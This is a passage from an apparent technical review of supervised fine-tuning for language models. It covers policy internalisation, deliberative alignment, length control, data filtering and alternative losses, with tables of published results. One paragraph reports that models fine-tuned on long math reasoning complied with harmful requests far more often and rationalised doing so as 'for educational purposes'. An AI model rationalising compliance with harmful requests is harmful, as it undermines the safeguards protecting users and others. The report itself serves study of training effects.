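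Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods. They had a language model label the methods in the solutions, which produced 138 labels. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and the trained models used these more often to solve problems in other subjects. A domain rule may similarly need demonstrations of its unusual cases. However, the best training data came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so SFT could reproduce the benefits of that stage but still depended on it.

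The dispute is therefore now about the training data rather than the loss function. The slogan is too strong as a general claim about SFT, but it describes what can happen when every demonstration follows one fixed rule. Both 2026 studies also measure how well reasoning skill transfers, which is different from obedience. A model may reason well about science and still disregard a new instruction from the hospital.

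### Learning a written policy

Companies often have long written policies, and putting one in every prompt uses a lot of computing power. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, tested whether SFT could teach a model the policy instead. They generated artificial policies for assistants that complete tasks with software tools. The demonstrations contained worked reasoning and correct actions, with a short identifier in place of the policy.

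They varied the number of nested conditions in a rule. For example, an airline's baggage fee might depend only on cabin class, or on cabin class, then membership status, then the number of bags. Each policy covered five types of task. The table shows the share of tasks that two 32-billion-parameter models completed.

| Model | Nested conditions | Policy in the prompt, no SFT | SFT, 1,000 demonstrations | SFT, 30,000 demonstrations |
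|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1 | 7% | 4% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2 | 4% | 3% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3 | 1% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 | 82% | 3% | 78% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 62% | 2% | 42% |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 53% | 1% | 36% |

A thousand demonstrations taught the models almost nothing about the policy. Thirty thousand were enough to teach one model simple rules but were much less effective for nested ones. SFT helped Qwen2.5 greatly because that model could hardly use a policy in its prompt. Qwen3 could use one, and it did better with the policy in its prompt than after any amount of SFT tested.

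These are success rates, and a model can fail a task without breaking a rule, since it may also use a tool incorrectly. For Qwen3 with three nested conditions, the violation rate after SFT could be anything up to 64%. A hospital would need to count violations separately, because a model that fails to book an appointment does less harm than one that books the wrong treatment.

Liu and colleagues also tested the models with new rules in the prompt that replaced some or all of the old policy. Without SFT, Qwen3 completed 53% of these tasks. The fine-tuned versions completed between 0% and 2%, regardless of the number of demonstrations. They also scored zero on questions about the policy's contents, compared with 76 out of 100 for the original model with the policy in its prompt.

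This resembles the Sokoban result. The identifier stood for the same rules throughout training, so training did not require the model to use a rule in the prompt. Varying the rules in the demonstrations might prevent the problem, as it did for the game commands, although Liu and colleagues did not test this. They found that further pretraining on paraphrases of the policy, questions about it and simulated cases raised success to 25% when only part of the policy changed. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) also found that a method combining such pretraining with SFT and reinforcement learning handled changed rules better than the simpler methods it tested.

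On τ-bench, a more realistic test of customer service, Liu and colleagues had only 282 successful demonstrations, and Qwen3 had produced them itself. The model completed 27.0% of the tasks with the policy in its prompt and 23.5% after SFT without it. Adding the further pretraining raised the latter figure to 28.7%.

For a hospital whose rules change often, keeping the current policy in the prompt is therefore safer than teaching it through SFT alone, but it does not guarantee that the model will follow the policy. In the artificial test with three nested conditions, Qwen3's success rate fell from 53% to 11% when the policy covered twelve types of task instead of five.

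### Reasoning over the text of a policy

In ordinary safety training, a model has to infer a policy from examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text of the policy and how to apply it. Developers put the relevant part of the policy in the prompt and have a reasoning model write its reasoning and an answer. A reward model, which is also given the policy, filters the results. The developers then delete the policy from the remaining prompts and fine-tune on those prompts with their reasoning and answers, so the model learns to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before it answers. Finally, reinforcement learning with the same reward model improves the reasoning.

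A demonstration based on a hospital's policy might begin with a patient asking for the dose of a rare antibiotic. In its reasoning, the assistant would quote the rule "state no dose without a source", note that the conversation contains no source, and conclude that it should refer the patient to a pharmacist. An ordinary demonstration would omit this reasoning, so the model would have to infer whether the reason for the referral was the antibiotic, the patient or the missing source.

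OpenAI used this method to train its o-series reasoning models. It reports that o1 refused more harmful requests than GPT-4o and fewer harmless ones. It also reports good generalisation to unfamiliar kinds of safety problem. But o1 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways, and o1's training included reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show how much SFT contributed.

Other researchers have built similar training data. *STAR-1* (2025) wrote policies for eight categories of harm, drawing on AI companies' published rules, and had DeepSeek-R1 reason over them for 41,000 requests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes Context Reasoner, which bases its reasoning examples on regulatory standards. The model that writes the demonstrations can also break the policy, which is one reason to filter its output. *Deliberative Alignment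 is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) counted harmful responses from several such models and found that larger ones were safer.

Training on reasoning that is not about the policy can instead make a model less likely to obey it. After fine-tuning on mathematics with long reasoning, the models that Ren and colleagues tested complied with harmful requests much more often. Their responses often began with a warning and then gave a reason to answer anyway, for example that the request was "for educational purposes". Such rationalisations appeared in 6% of the base model's responses and 67% of the fine-tuned model's. When Ren and colleagues removed the long reasoning from the demonstrations but kept the problems and final solutions, the figure was 31%. None of these demonstrations concerned harmful requests, so a hospital needs to retest whether its model follows its rules after any further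 fine-tuning, even on an unrelated subject.

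## Can demonstrations teach a model how long an answer should be?

A hospital may ask its assistant for an appointment reminder of at most 30 words, and a program can check whether the answer meets that limit. Most patients don't state a length, so the model must choose a suitable one. Someone who asks whether to take a tablet with food expects a sentence, while someone who asks about living with a new diagnosis may want two pages. Only a judge who knows what the reader needs can assess the model's choice. A model can be good at meeting stated limits and bad at choosing lengths, or the reverse.

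### How an answer ends

The software almost always draws the end token after a complete sentence. If its probability is 0.25 at every sentence end, answers average four sentences, and if it is 0.20, they average five.

A 400-token demonstration contains one end token, so only one of its 400 loss terms raises the probability of stopping. The other terms lower the end token's score in proportion to its current probability, which is close to zero mid-sentence. Training therefore adjusts length mainly at sentence ends. In a 20-sentence demonstration, 19 sentence ends train the model to continue and one trains it to stop.

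A model copies the usual length of the demonstrations for each kind of prompt because it treats similar prompts alike. *LongWriter* (2024) tested this by removing long answers from the fine-tuning data. When answers in the data were limited to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words, the models' longest outputs were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. According to *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024), answers of more than 2,000 words make up about 0.1% of the data for fine-tuning chat models.

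Models copy the lengths of machine-written demonstrations too. After *π²* (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on a larger model's reasoning, the two models' output lengths had very similar distributions.

Training on concise data can produce concise models. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) describes models that answer questions about images in about 30 tokens, compared with 1,284 for Qwen3.5-4B. The four-billion-parameter version was 69.1% accurate, compared with 70.4% for Qwen3.5-4B. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in data curation, and these two models differ in more than their training data. But DatologyAI's model also beat an otherwise identical one trained on uncurated data by 14 percentage points, with less than half the computation per correct answer. DatologyAI says it curated data at the pretraining stage, so the result does not isolate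 the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

### Meeting a stated length

Developers can easily make demonstrations for stated lengths by measuring an existing answer and adding its length to the prompt, so every demonstration meets its target. Schenke and Baumann (2025) did this in *Controlled Diversity* with four measures: characters, letters, speaking time and printed width. One pass through 128,000 examples reduced the average deviation of Llama 3.1 8B from 108% of the target to 7.6%. Two more passes reduced it to about 6%, and further training with ORPO, which also uses rejected answers, brought it down to 3.1%.

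The skill did not extend far beyond the training data. When asked for exactly 100 characters, the model wrote 105, but when asked for 10, a length outside its training range, it wrote 74. It also missed targets given in words, a unit it had not been trained on.

One difficulty is that models are poor at measuring their own text. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the lengths of their own summaries, and the errors grew with length. To correct this, they have software count the text after each sentence and insert the running total for the model to read before it continues. The table shows the average error of Qwen3 8B on general questions, for targets of 100 to 400 tokens, 100 to 400 words or 5 to 30 sentences.

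| Method | Error in tokens | Error in words | Error in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the prompt only | 59.8 | 46.1 | 1.8 |
| SFT | 23.7 | 27.7 | 2.2 |
| Running count, no training | 61.0 | 20.9 | 0.1 |
| SFT with running count | 16.4 | 14.1 | 0.4 |

SFT alone helped the model meet length targets set in tokens or words, but not in sentences. The running count helped most with sentences, but without training the model sometimes reached the target at the expense of the content. In the token test, an LLM judge's quality score fell from 7.8 to 6.8, while SFT with the running count raised it to 8.0. Training was not always necessary, since adding one worked example to the prompt along with the running count reduced the token error to 10.3 and left quality unchanged.

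Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, found that SFT can also make models worse at meeting a stated length. They trained four models on 8,732 examples with targets from 10 to 4,000 words. For comparison, they used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|L - c|}{c}\right),$$

where $c$ is the requested number of words and $L$ the actual number. An answer of 80 words to a request for 100 earns 0.8. Their own method, LARFT, adds an exercise in which the model counts the words in its outputs. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

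| Training | Length score, wide range of targets | Average error in words, short targets | Length score, long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 24.0 | 78.9 |
| SFT | 30.1 | 47.8 | 82.0 |
| Length reward | 70.9 | 9.0 | 93.8 |
| LARFT | 80.6 | 7.0 | 96.8 |

In all four models, SFT improved the length score for long texts but worsened the other two measures. Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Long demonstrations contribute most of the loss, which may weaken the effect of the length instruction, and the demonstrations include no answers of the wrong length. The second can't be the whole explanation, because the demonstrations that worked for Schenke and Baumann also lacked such answers. Schenke and Baumann used far more examples and tested within the training range, while Xiao and colleagues used a narrow range of targets and the model's own answers. Nobody has varied these factors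 separately.

Models fine-tuned only on the counting exercise followed length instructions about as well as before. Models fine-tuned on the exercise and then trained with the length reward did better than models trained with the reward alone.

### Failing to stop

A model may meet the length target and then add another sentence. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions*, Nishida and Ishiguro (2026) fine-tuned models on 1,752 one-sentence descriptions of photographs. The prompts asked for 10 to 14 or 20 to 24 words. For a 32-billion-parameter model, SFT raised the share of descriptions within two words of the requested range from 53% to 98%.

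They then asked the same model for 15 to 20 or 30 to 40 words and allowed several sentences. Only 21% of its descriptions were in the requested range, and most of the others were too long. Of the 253 over-long responses to requests for 30 to 40 words, 232 (92%) could have stopped at an earlier sentence end with an acceptable number of words and sentences. The software always chose the most likely token, so at each of these points some other token was more likely than the end token. The model had been trained on one-sentence demonstrations, so it had no practice in choosing among several places to stop.

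A stopping rule fixed many of these failures without more training. The software ended the text after the first sentence that brought it to both the minimum word count and the required number of sentences. The share of descriptions that met all requirements for vocabulary, syntax and length rose from 11.5% to 34.6%. However, the rule can remove useful content. In a version of the model with additional preference training, it reduced the share of important facts mentioned by 4.8 percentage points.

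### Choosing a length when none is stated

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measures excess length with YapBench, a set of 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. The prompts are 60 unclear messages (such as "help" or "42"), 126 factual questions and 118 requests for one line of code. Each comes with a minimal sufficient answer. For "Who wrote 1984?" it is "George Orwell" (13 characters), so a 60-character reply has an excess of 47. The overall score is the average of the three categories' median excesses.

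| Model | Overall | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 426 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

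GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest excess-length score of the 76 models tested, and GLM-4.5 had the highest. The newest models were from late 2025. Excess length rose only slightly with release date (a correlation of 0.21), and it can change greatly between versions. GLM-4.7 scored 66, less than a twentieth of GLM-4.5's score. A model can also be concise in one category and wordy in another. GPT-5 added almost no excess length to factual answers but wrote long replies to unclear messages, where a short request for clarification would have been enough.

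These scores do not show which stage of training causes the excess. It could come from demonstrations or from preference training, because reward models tend to rate long answers higher. YapBench also does not test whether a model can choose a fitting length, because every prompt calls for a short answer. It does not check correctness, and it gives answers that are too short an excess of zero, so a model that replied "OK" to every prompt would get an almost perfect score.

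Much of the extra text seems unnecessary. *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) shortened answers by combining instructions to be brief with changes to the end token's score and checks that the answer was complete. The average quality score fell only from 8.42 to 8.04 out of 10, whereas cutting answers off at the same length reduced it to 6.46.

### Do long answers cause errors?

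Wordy answers are often less accurate. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) asked 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long, and told the models to be as concise as possible. GPT-4 still used more than three words about half the time. On questions about research papers, the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the response was 27.6 percentage points lower for longer responses. Extra words can't lower this score, so length alone doesn't explain the gap.

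The models were also less certain when they gave wordy answers. In these answers, they repeated the question, stayed vague or listed several possible answers. This suggests that uncertainty causes both the errors and the extra words. If so, shortening an answer would not make it correct.

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, argues that wordiness itself causes errors. When prompts limited models to short answers, large models' accuracy rose by 26.3 points and small models' accuracy fell by 3.1. But Hakim tested only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones. With problems selected this way, almost any change of prompt is likely to help large models and hurt small ones. A test on all 1,485 problems would be more convincing. Brevity did not help large models catch up with small ones on questions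 that required combining several sentences of a passage.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o for biographies and varied only the requested length. At 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were correct, and at 500 words, 90.5% were. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, the longer biography contains nearly nine times as many errors.

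Zhao and colleagues then looked for the cause and found that accuracy fell when the model had to write more about one subject. When it wrote 400 words each on early life and career, 86.0% of the facts were correct, compared with 88.3% when it wrote 200 words on each. The model seems to state its most reliable facts first and then turn to less certain ones. Error accumulation did not explain the drop, since putting a false statement in the first sentence did not make the rest of the biography less accurate. The amount of preceding text did not explain it either, since a 200-word section on a person's career was about 92.5% accurate however much came before it.

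A request for more text can therefore cause errors, at least in factual writing. Reasoning is different because the extra text may contain necessary steps. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) found that models with longer outputs were generally more accurate on one medical and one mathematical dataset. On another dataset, standard SFT produced the longest outputs but was much less accurate than the other methods. Its long outputs often rambled, repeated themselves or imitated the dataset's style.

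### One question from two readers

Suppose a patient in a hurry and a pharmacy student both ask, "Can I take this antibiotic with milk?" A good answer for the patient is "No, take it with water." The student should get the same sentence followed by 150 words on how calcium binds to the drug and reduces its absorption.

Suppose the prompts contain only the question, and 60% of the demonstrations are one-sentence answers for patients while the rest are long explanations for students. The best-fitting model then stops after the first sentence 60% of the time, whoever is asking. It gives 40% of patients the long explanation and 60% of students the short answer. More demonstrations of this kind would not help, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes the readers.

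The prompts therefore need some sign of the reader's situation, such as "I'm at the pharmacy counter" or "I'm revising for an exam". Each question should appear in prompts from both patients and students. If patients asked only about doses and students only about mechanisms, the model could predict the length from the subject alone. The signs should also vary in wording, so that the model does not depend on one phrase.

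Even with such data, the training signal for learning the difference is weak, as with the dose in the leaflet. A model that used the sign perfectly would lower its loss by only about 0.67 nats per answer.

The demonstrations must also include hurried patients who need more than a sentence. Someone who has taken a double dose, for example, needs to know which symptoms are dangerous and whom to call. Without such cases, the model may learn to give every hurried patient one sentence.

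*ControlMed* (2025) built a similar dataset for a medical model. A language model shortened long reasoning by removing unnecessary steps, and a marker in each example labelled the reasoning as short, medium or long. This lets a user set the length of the model's reasoning, but it does not teach the model to infer from a question how much the reader wants to know. To test this, the hospital could take new questions, change only the cue that shows who is asking, and have a pharmacist check that the shorter answers still contain everything the patient needs.

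## Can better data or a different loss repair supervised fine-tuning?

A model that perfectly fits its demonstrations reproduces their faults at the same rate, so an obvious repair is to remove the faulty demonstrations before training.

### Filtering the demonstrations

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 demonstrations, and 200 of them (2%) state a dose without a source. A checker that misses a quarter of violations catches 150. Removing those leaves 50 violations among 9,850 demonstrations, or about 0.5%. A second checker with the same miss rate would lower this to about 0.13% if its misses were unrelated to the first's. If both miss the same kind of violation, such as a dose written out in words, the second check may remove nothing.

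Filtering out faulty demonstrations does not make the model fit the remaining ones better. If the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the model is 0.1 nats over whole answers, cutting the share of faulty demonstrations from 2% to 0.5% lowers the highest possible violation rate only from about 15% to 11%.

Filtering for quality has a further weakness, because SFT weights every demonstration that passes equally. According to *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), this pulls the expected quality of a model's answers towards the average of the selected set rather than towards its best answers. If the hospital keeps every leaflet that scores at least 7 out of 10 and these average 7.8, a well-fitted model's leaflets will also average about 7.8. Higher-scoring data is also not always more useful for training. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) reports that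 data with high reward scores impaired the mathematical reasoning of small models.

Filters can also remove the examples a model most needs. If most violations occur in leaflets about rare antibiotics, filtering will leave few such leaflets in the training data. Correcting the faulty demonstrations instead would keep them. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, where a stronger model makes the smallest edit that fixes each wrong step.

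### Training on the model's own successes

In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a checker discards those that fail, and SFT trains the model on the rest. The model therefore trains on prefixes it wrote itself, which reduces the mismatch that teacher forcing creates. The checker is essential because a model's unchecked answers contain made-up claims, as Becker and colleagues found.

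Developers can repeat the procedure with the improved model. If the model fits the surviving answers well, each round removes more violations, but any kind of violation that the checker never catches will remain.

On-policy SFT generates new answers at every training step. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, derive it by simplifying the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO. They remove GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model and its comparison of each answer with the rest of its group. Apart from a scaling factor, the gradient that remains is

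$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\left[ r(y) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right],$$

where $r(y)$ is 1 if the answer is correct and at most 3,500 tokens long, and 0 otherwise. The sum is the gradient that SFT uses to make $y$ more likely. Each answer that passes therefore acts as a demonstration, and each one that fails has no effect. Only the source of the data differs from ordinary SFT.

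Zhao and colleagues used this method to shorten the reasoning of two models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. On five mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average output fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, and its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. The seven-billion-parameter model's output fell from 8,199 tokens to 2,454, and its accuracy from 73.3% to 72.8%.

The answers had to be freshly generated. When the researchers instead generated data for 50 steps at a time, trained on it and repeated this seven times with the same filter, the answers became only modestly shorter and accuracy dropped substantially. How the loss was scaled also mattered. Dividing each answer's loss by that answer's length gives each token in a short answer more weight, and with this version both length and accuracy fell almost to zero after about 250 steps. Dividing by the length of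 the longest answer in the batch prevented the collapse.

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem and count its tokens, but it can't check most of what matters in a leaflet. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to succeed sometimes without help. If the model obeys a rule in one answer out of 1,000, eight attempts at a prompt will include a success less than 1% of the time. Demonstrations from a more capable model can supply the missing successes, as in the experiments of Hou and colleagues, where SFT matched reinforcement learning after training on enough outputs from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

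Repeated training on verified successes can also break down. In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to delete disposable files without harming protected ones or making the system unusable. In each round, they collected the model's successful attempts and fine-tuned the original model again on up to three recent collections, along with 500 fixed examples. With standard SFT, every run ended between rounds 6 and 8 because the model no longer succeeded often enough to supply training data for the next round. With a different loss, all three runs lasted the full ten rounds and reached an average success rate of 92.3%.

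### Giving tokens different weights

Many alternative losses multiply each token's log-loss by a weight $w_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} w_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A hospital could weight each token by how serious an error there would be. In the earlier leaflet example, a weight of 10 on the dose token would raise the gain from a better dose from 0.64 nats to 6.4, more than the 3 nats gained from better style. But someone would have to mark the important tokens in every demonstration, and most published methods instead calculate the weights from the model's own predictions.

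Li and colleagues study a family of losses that depend on the probability $p$ of the demonstrated token:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this loss becomes the standard log-loss, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is $1 - p$. The upward push on the demonstrated token's score is $p^\alpha(1-p)$, so a larger $\alpha$ reduces the influence of improbable tokens.

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push, log-loss | Push, α = 1 | Push, α = 10 |
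|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

These losses also change what a perfect fit would be. Suppose the demonstrators choose token $i$ with probability $r_i$ after some prefix. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the distribution with the lowest average loss is

$$P_i \propto r_i^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

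which is the demonstrators' distribution at a temperature of $1 - \alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ therefore makes rare faults rarer. At $\alpha = 1$, the best-fitting model always chooses the most common token. Rare faults disappear, but so does rare content that some readers need. If 60% of the demonstrations stop after one sentence and nothing in the prompt identifies the reader, the model will always stop there, and no pharmacy student will get the longer explanation.

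Li and colleagues compared the losses on subjects in which the models were strong, middling or very weak. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over several benchmarks for mathematics and medicine.

| Subject | Model | Before SFT | Log-loss | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
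| Medical reasoning | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Medical reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Text puzzles | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |
| Text puzzles | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

For mathematics, training on the improbable tokens caused most of the harm. When Li and colleagues kept the log-loss but ignored every token with a probability below 0.2, the larger Qwen model reached 38.2%, slightly more than with $\alpha = 1$. In another test, a smaller Qwen model did best when trained on only the most probable tenth of the tokens. For the unfamiliar puzzles, however, the improbable tokens contained what the models had to learn.

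Model size had a similar effect. On general instruction data, a three-billion-parameter model gave better answers after training with the log-loss, while a 14-billion-parameter model did better with $\alpha = 1$. Li and colleagues advise measuring the probabilities a model gives to the demonstrations before choosing a loss. For medical reasoning, where these probabilities were intermediate, the choice made little difference, and the researchers suggest that better data may help more.

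*Don't Force the Fit* proposes a bounded log-likelihood loss, which limits the gradient from improbable tokens and otherwise keeps training close to normal. The loss has no extra setting like $\alpha$ to adjust. The paper reports better results on reasoning benchmarks for models of various sizes. The loss is motivated by the idea that improbable tokens are often just a matter of phrasing, which is less relevant when a model has to learn an unfamiliar dose.

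Reducing the influence of improbable tokens may also preserve a model's prior knowledge. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* attributes most of the loss of that knowledge during SFT to these tokens.

### Noise or missing knowledge?

An improbable token may be an arbitrary choice of words or a fact the model lacks. Yu and colleagues note that probability alone cannot distinguish a hard reasoning step from noise. Some methods in their survey train only on the tokens with the highest loss, while others do the opposite and train only on tokens with a high probability.

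Suppose a model gives the correct dose of 250 mg a probability of 0.1 and the wrong dose of 500 mg a probability of 0.9. The log-loss pushes the score of the correct dose up by 0.90, but the loss with $\alpha = 1$ pushes it up by only 0.09. A loss that weights updates by the model's own probabilities therefore does little to correct a confident error. Li and colleagues warn that confident hallucinations make probability an unreliable measure of what a model can do.

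*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* explains the problem by calculating the target distribution towards which each loss pushes the model. The target gives probability $w$, between 0 and 1, to the demonstrated token and distributes the remaining $1 - w$ in proportion to the model's current predictions. When $w$ is small, the model is trained mostly to match its own current predictions.

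The paper's own method, Target-SFT, also uses $p$ as the weight but distributes the remainder according to a mixture of the model's predictions and a teacher model's. In the dose example, suppose the teacher gives 250 mg a probability of 0.9 and the mixture weights both models equally. The mixture then gives each dose 0.5, so the target for 250 mg is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The push is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45, five times as large as without the teacher. Target-SFT beat the other losses in all ten combinations of model and reasoning dataset tested. For a new medicine, however, it requires a teacher that already gives the correct dose a high probability.

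Ng and Dodgson's most successful loss combined probability weights, which have the same gradient as $\alpha = 1$, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's next-token distributions. The self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used to counter forgetting has a similar penalty. The table compares the four losses at round 6. The last column gives the results when Ng and Dodgson retrained the original model on the successes from the runs that used probability weights alone.

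| Loss | Success on its own data | Success on data from the probability-weighted runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.2% | 54.2% |
| SFT with penalty | 3.0% | 51.7% |
| Probability weights | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Probability weights with penalty | 61.5% | 66.8% |

The penalty may work better when combined with probability weights. Suppose the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.1, and training has reduced the probability of an alternative from 0.7 to 0.2. Standard SFT pushes the alternative's score down by a further 0.20, while the penalty pushes it up by only 0.05. Probability weights shrink the downward push to 0.02, so the penalty can restore the alternative.

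SFT did much better on the second set of data than on its own data, so the loss in a single round did not cause SFT's failure. Each loss also affected which successes were available for later rounds. The experiment covers one model and one task, and a separate test on learning from documents suggested that standard SFT might be preferable elsewhere.

All these weighted losses still add up a separate term for each token, so a misspecified model's errors can grow with length in the worst case, as Rohatgi and colleagues proved.

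### Comparing generated text with real text

Energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), which Jelassi and colleagues propose, trains on short passages that the model writes itself. It needs no checker, only examples of real text. One training step works as follows:

1. The software takes the beginning of a real text as the prompt, and the model writes several continuations of eight tokens each.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads each continuation together with the prompt, and also reads the real continuation. Its internal activations at three depths become a list of numbers, the features of that text.
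3. Each generated continuation earns a reward for having features like those of the real one and loses some for resembling the other generated continuations.
4. Training makes continuations with relatively high rewards more likely.

If $\phi(y)$ stands for the features of the real continuation and $\phi(\hat y_j)$ for those of the $j$-th of $n$ generated ones, the basic reward is

$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat y_j) \cdot \phi(y) - \frac{2}{n-1} \sum_{k \ne j} \phi(\hat y_j) \cdot \phi(\hat y_k).$$

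The dots denote inner products, which are larger for more similar features. Suppose two of three continuations are identical and have a similarity of 0.8 to the real text. The third has a similarity of 0.6 to the real text and 0 to the other two. The identical ones each get 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, while the third gets 1.2 − 0 = 1.2. Without the second term, training would favour the continuation closest to the real text and reduce variety.

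Together, these rewards reduce the squared distance between the average features of generated and real continuations. If the features are detailed enough, this distance is zero only when the model reproduces the distribution of the real text exactly. EBFT therefore has the same optimum as the log-loss, and a model that reached it would still break a rule in 2% of its outputs, as the demonstrations do.

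Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT with SFT and reinforcement learning, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for code and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for translation. In reinforcement learning, the reward for code was passing all of a program's tests, and the reward for translation was BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. The table shows each method's best results. COMET is a learned score for translation quality.

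| Method | Programs correct | Validation loss, code | COMET | Validation loss, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 48.4% | 0.338 | 0.644 | 1.870 |
| SFT | 48.3% | 0.289 | 0.717 | 1.782 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.5% | 0.774 | 0.697 | 2.454 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 0.207 | 0.725 | 1.670 |

EBFT achieved a lower next-token loss on held-out text than SFT, although SFT minimises that loss directly. On code, this was still true when Jelassi and colleagues removed the log-loss from EBFT's training. They suggest that matching features approximates a log-loss on whole sequences when the model is already close to the data.

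EBFT's advantage over reinforcement learning was less consistent. After a round of SFT, reinforcement learning produced a correct program in 52.9% of single random attempts, compared with 51.0% for EBFT. Reinforcement learning also had the highest BLEU score when the model always chose the most likely token, as one might expect, since BLEU was its reward. EBFT's practical advantage is clearer where no such reward exists. On raw code without tests, it raised the share of correct programs to 54.8%, compared with 50.4% for SFT.

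In programming languages missing from the instruction data, SFT lowered the share of correct programs from 50.6% to 46.5%, while EBFT raised it to 52.4%.

EBFT improved the match in features well beyond the eight tokens used in training, which suggests that it reduces drift. But each update takes longer than in SFT, and the experiments covered only code and translation, with models of at most seven billion parameters. The experiments did not test whether page seven of a document agrees with page two. Two leaflets that differ only in a dose may also have such similar features that the safe one and the dangerous one would get nearly the same reward.

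## What does training on preferences and rewards add, and where does it fail?

Preference training and reinforcement learning add negative examples, often ones that the model wrote itself, and judgements of complete answers. For example, a pharmacist who compares two leaflets that differ only in a dose can tell at once which one to reject. These methods can use that judgement directly, whereas SFT cannot because it needs a text to imitate.

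Preference training can change behaviour that SFT leaves unchanged. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tested OLMo 2 7B after each training stage, using requests for advice in which a comforting reply can fail to address what the user wants to achieve. For one type of request, the failure rate was 52.3% both before and after SFT, and DPO reduced it to 13.8%. For another type, most of the improvement came with SFT, probably because it taught the model to follow instructions. The two stages used different data and different losses, so the result does not isolate the effect of the loss.

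### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score, $r(x, y)$. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a layer that outputs one number, then train it on pairs in which people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

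Only the difference between the two scores matters. If the scores are 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if a person prefers that answer and 1.31 if they prefer the other.

Reinforcement learning then looks for a language model $P_\theta$ with a high average reward that stays close to a reference model $P_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT:

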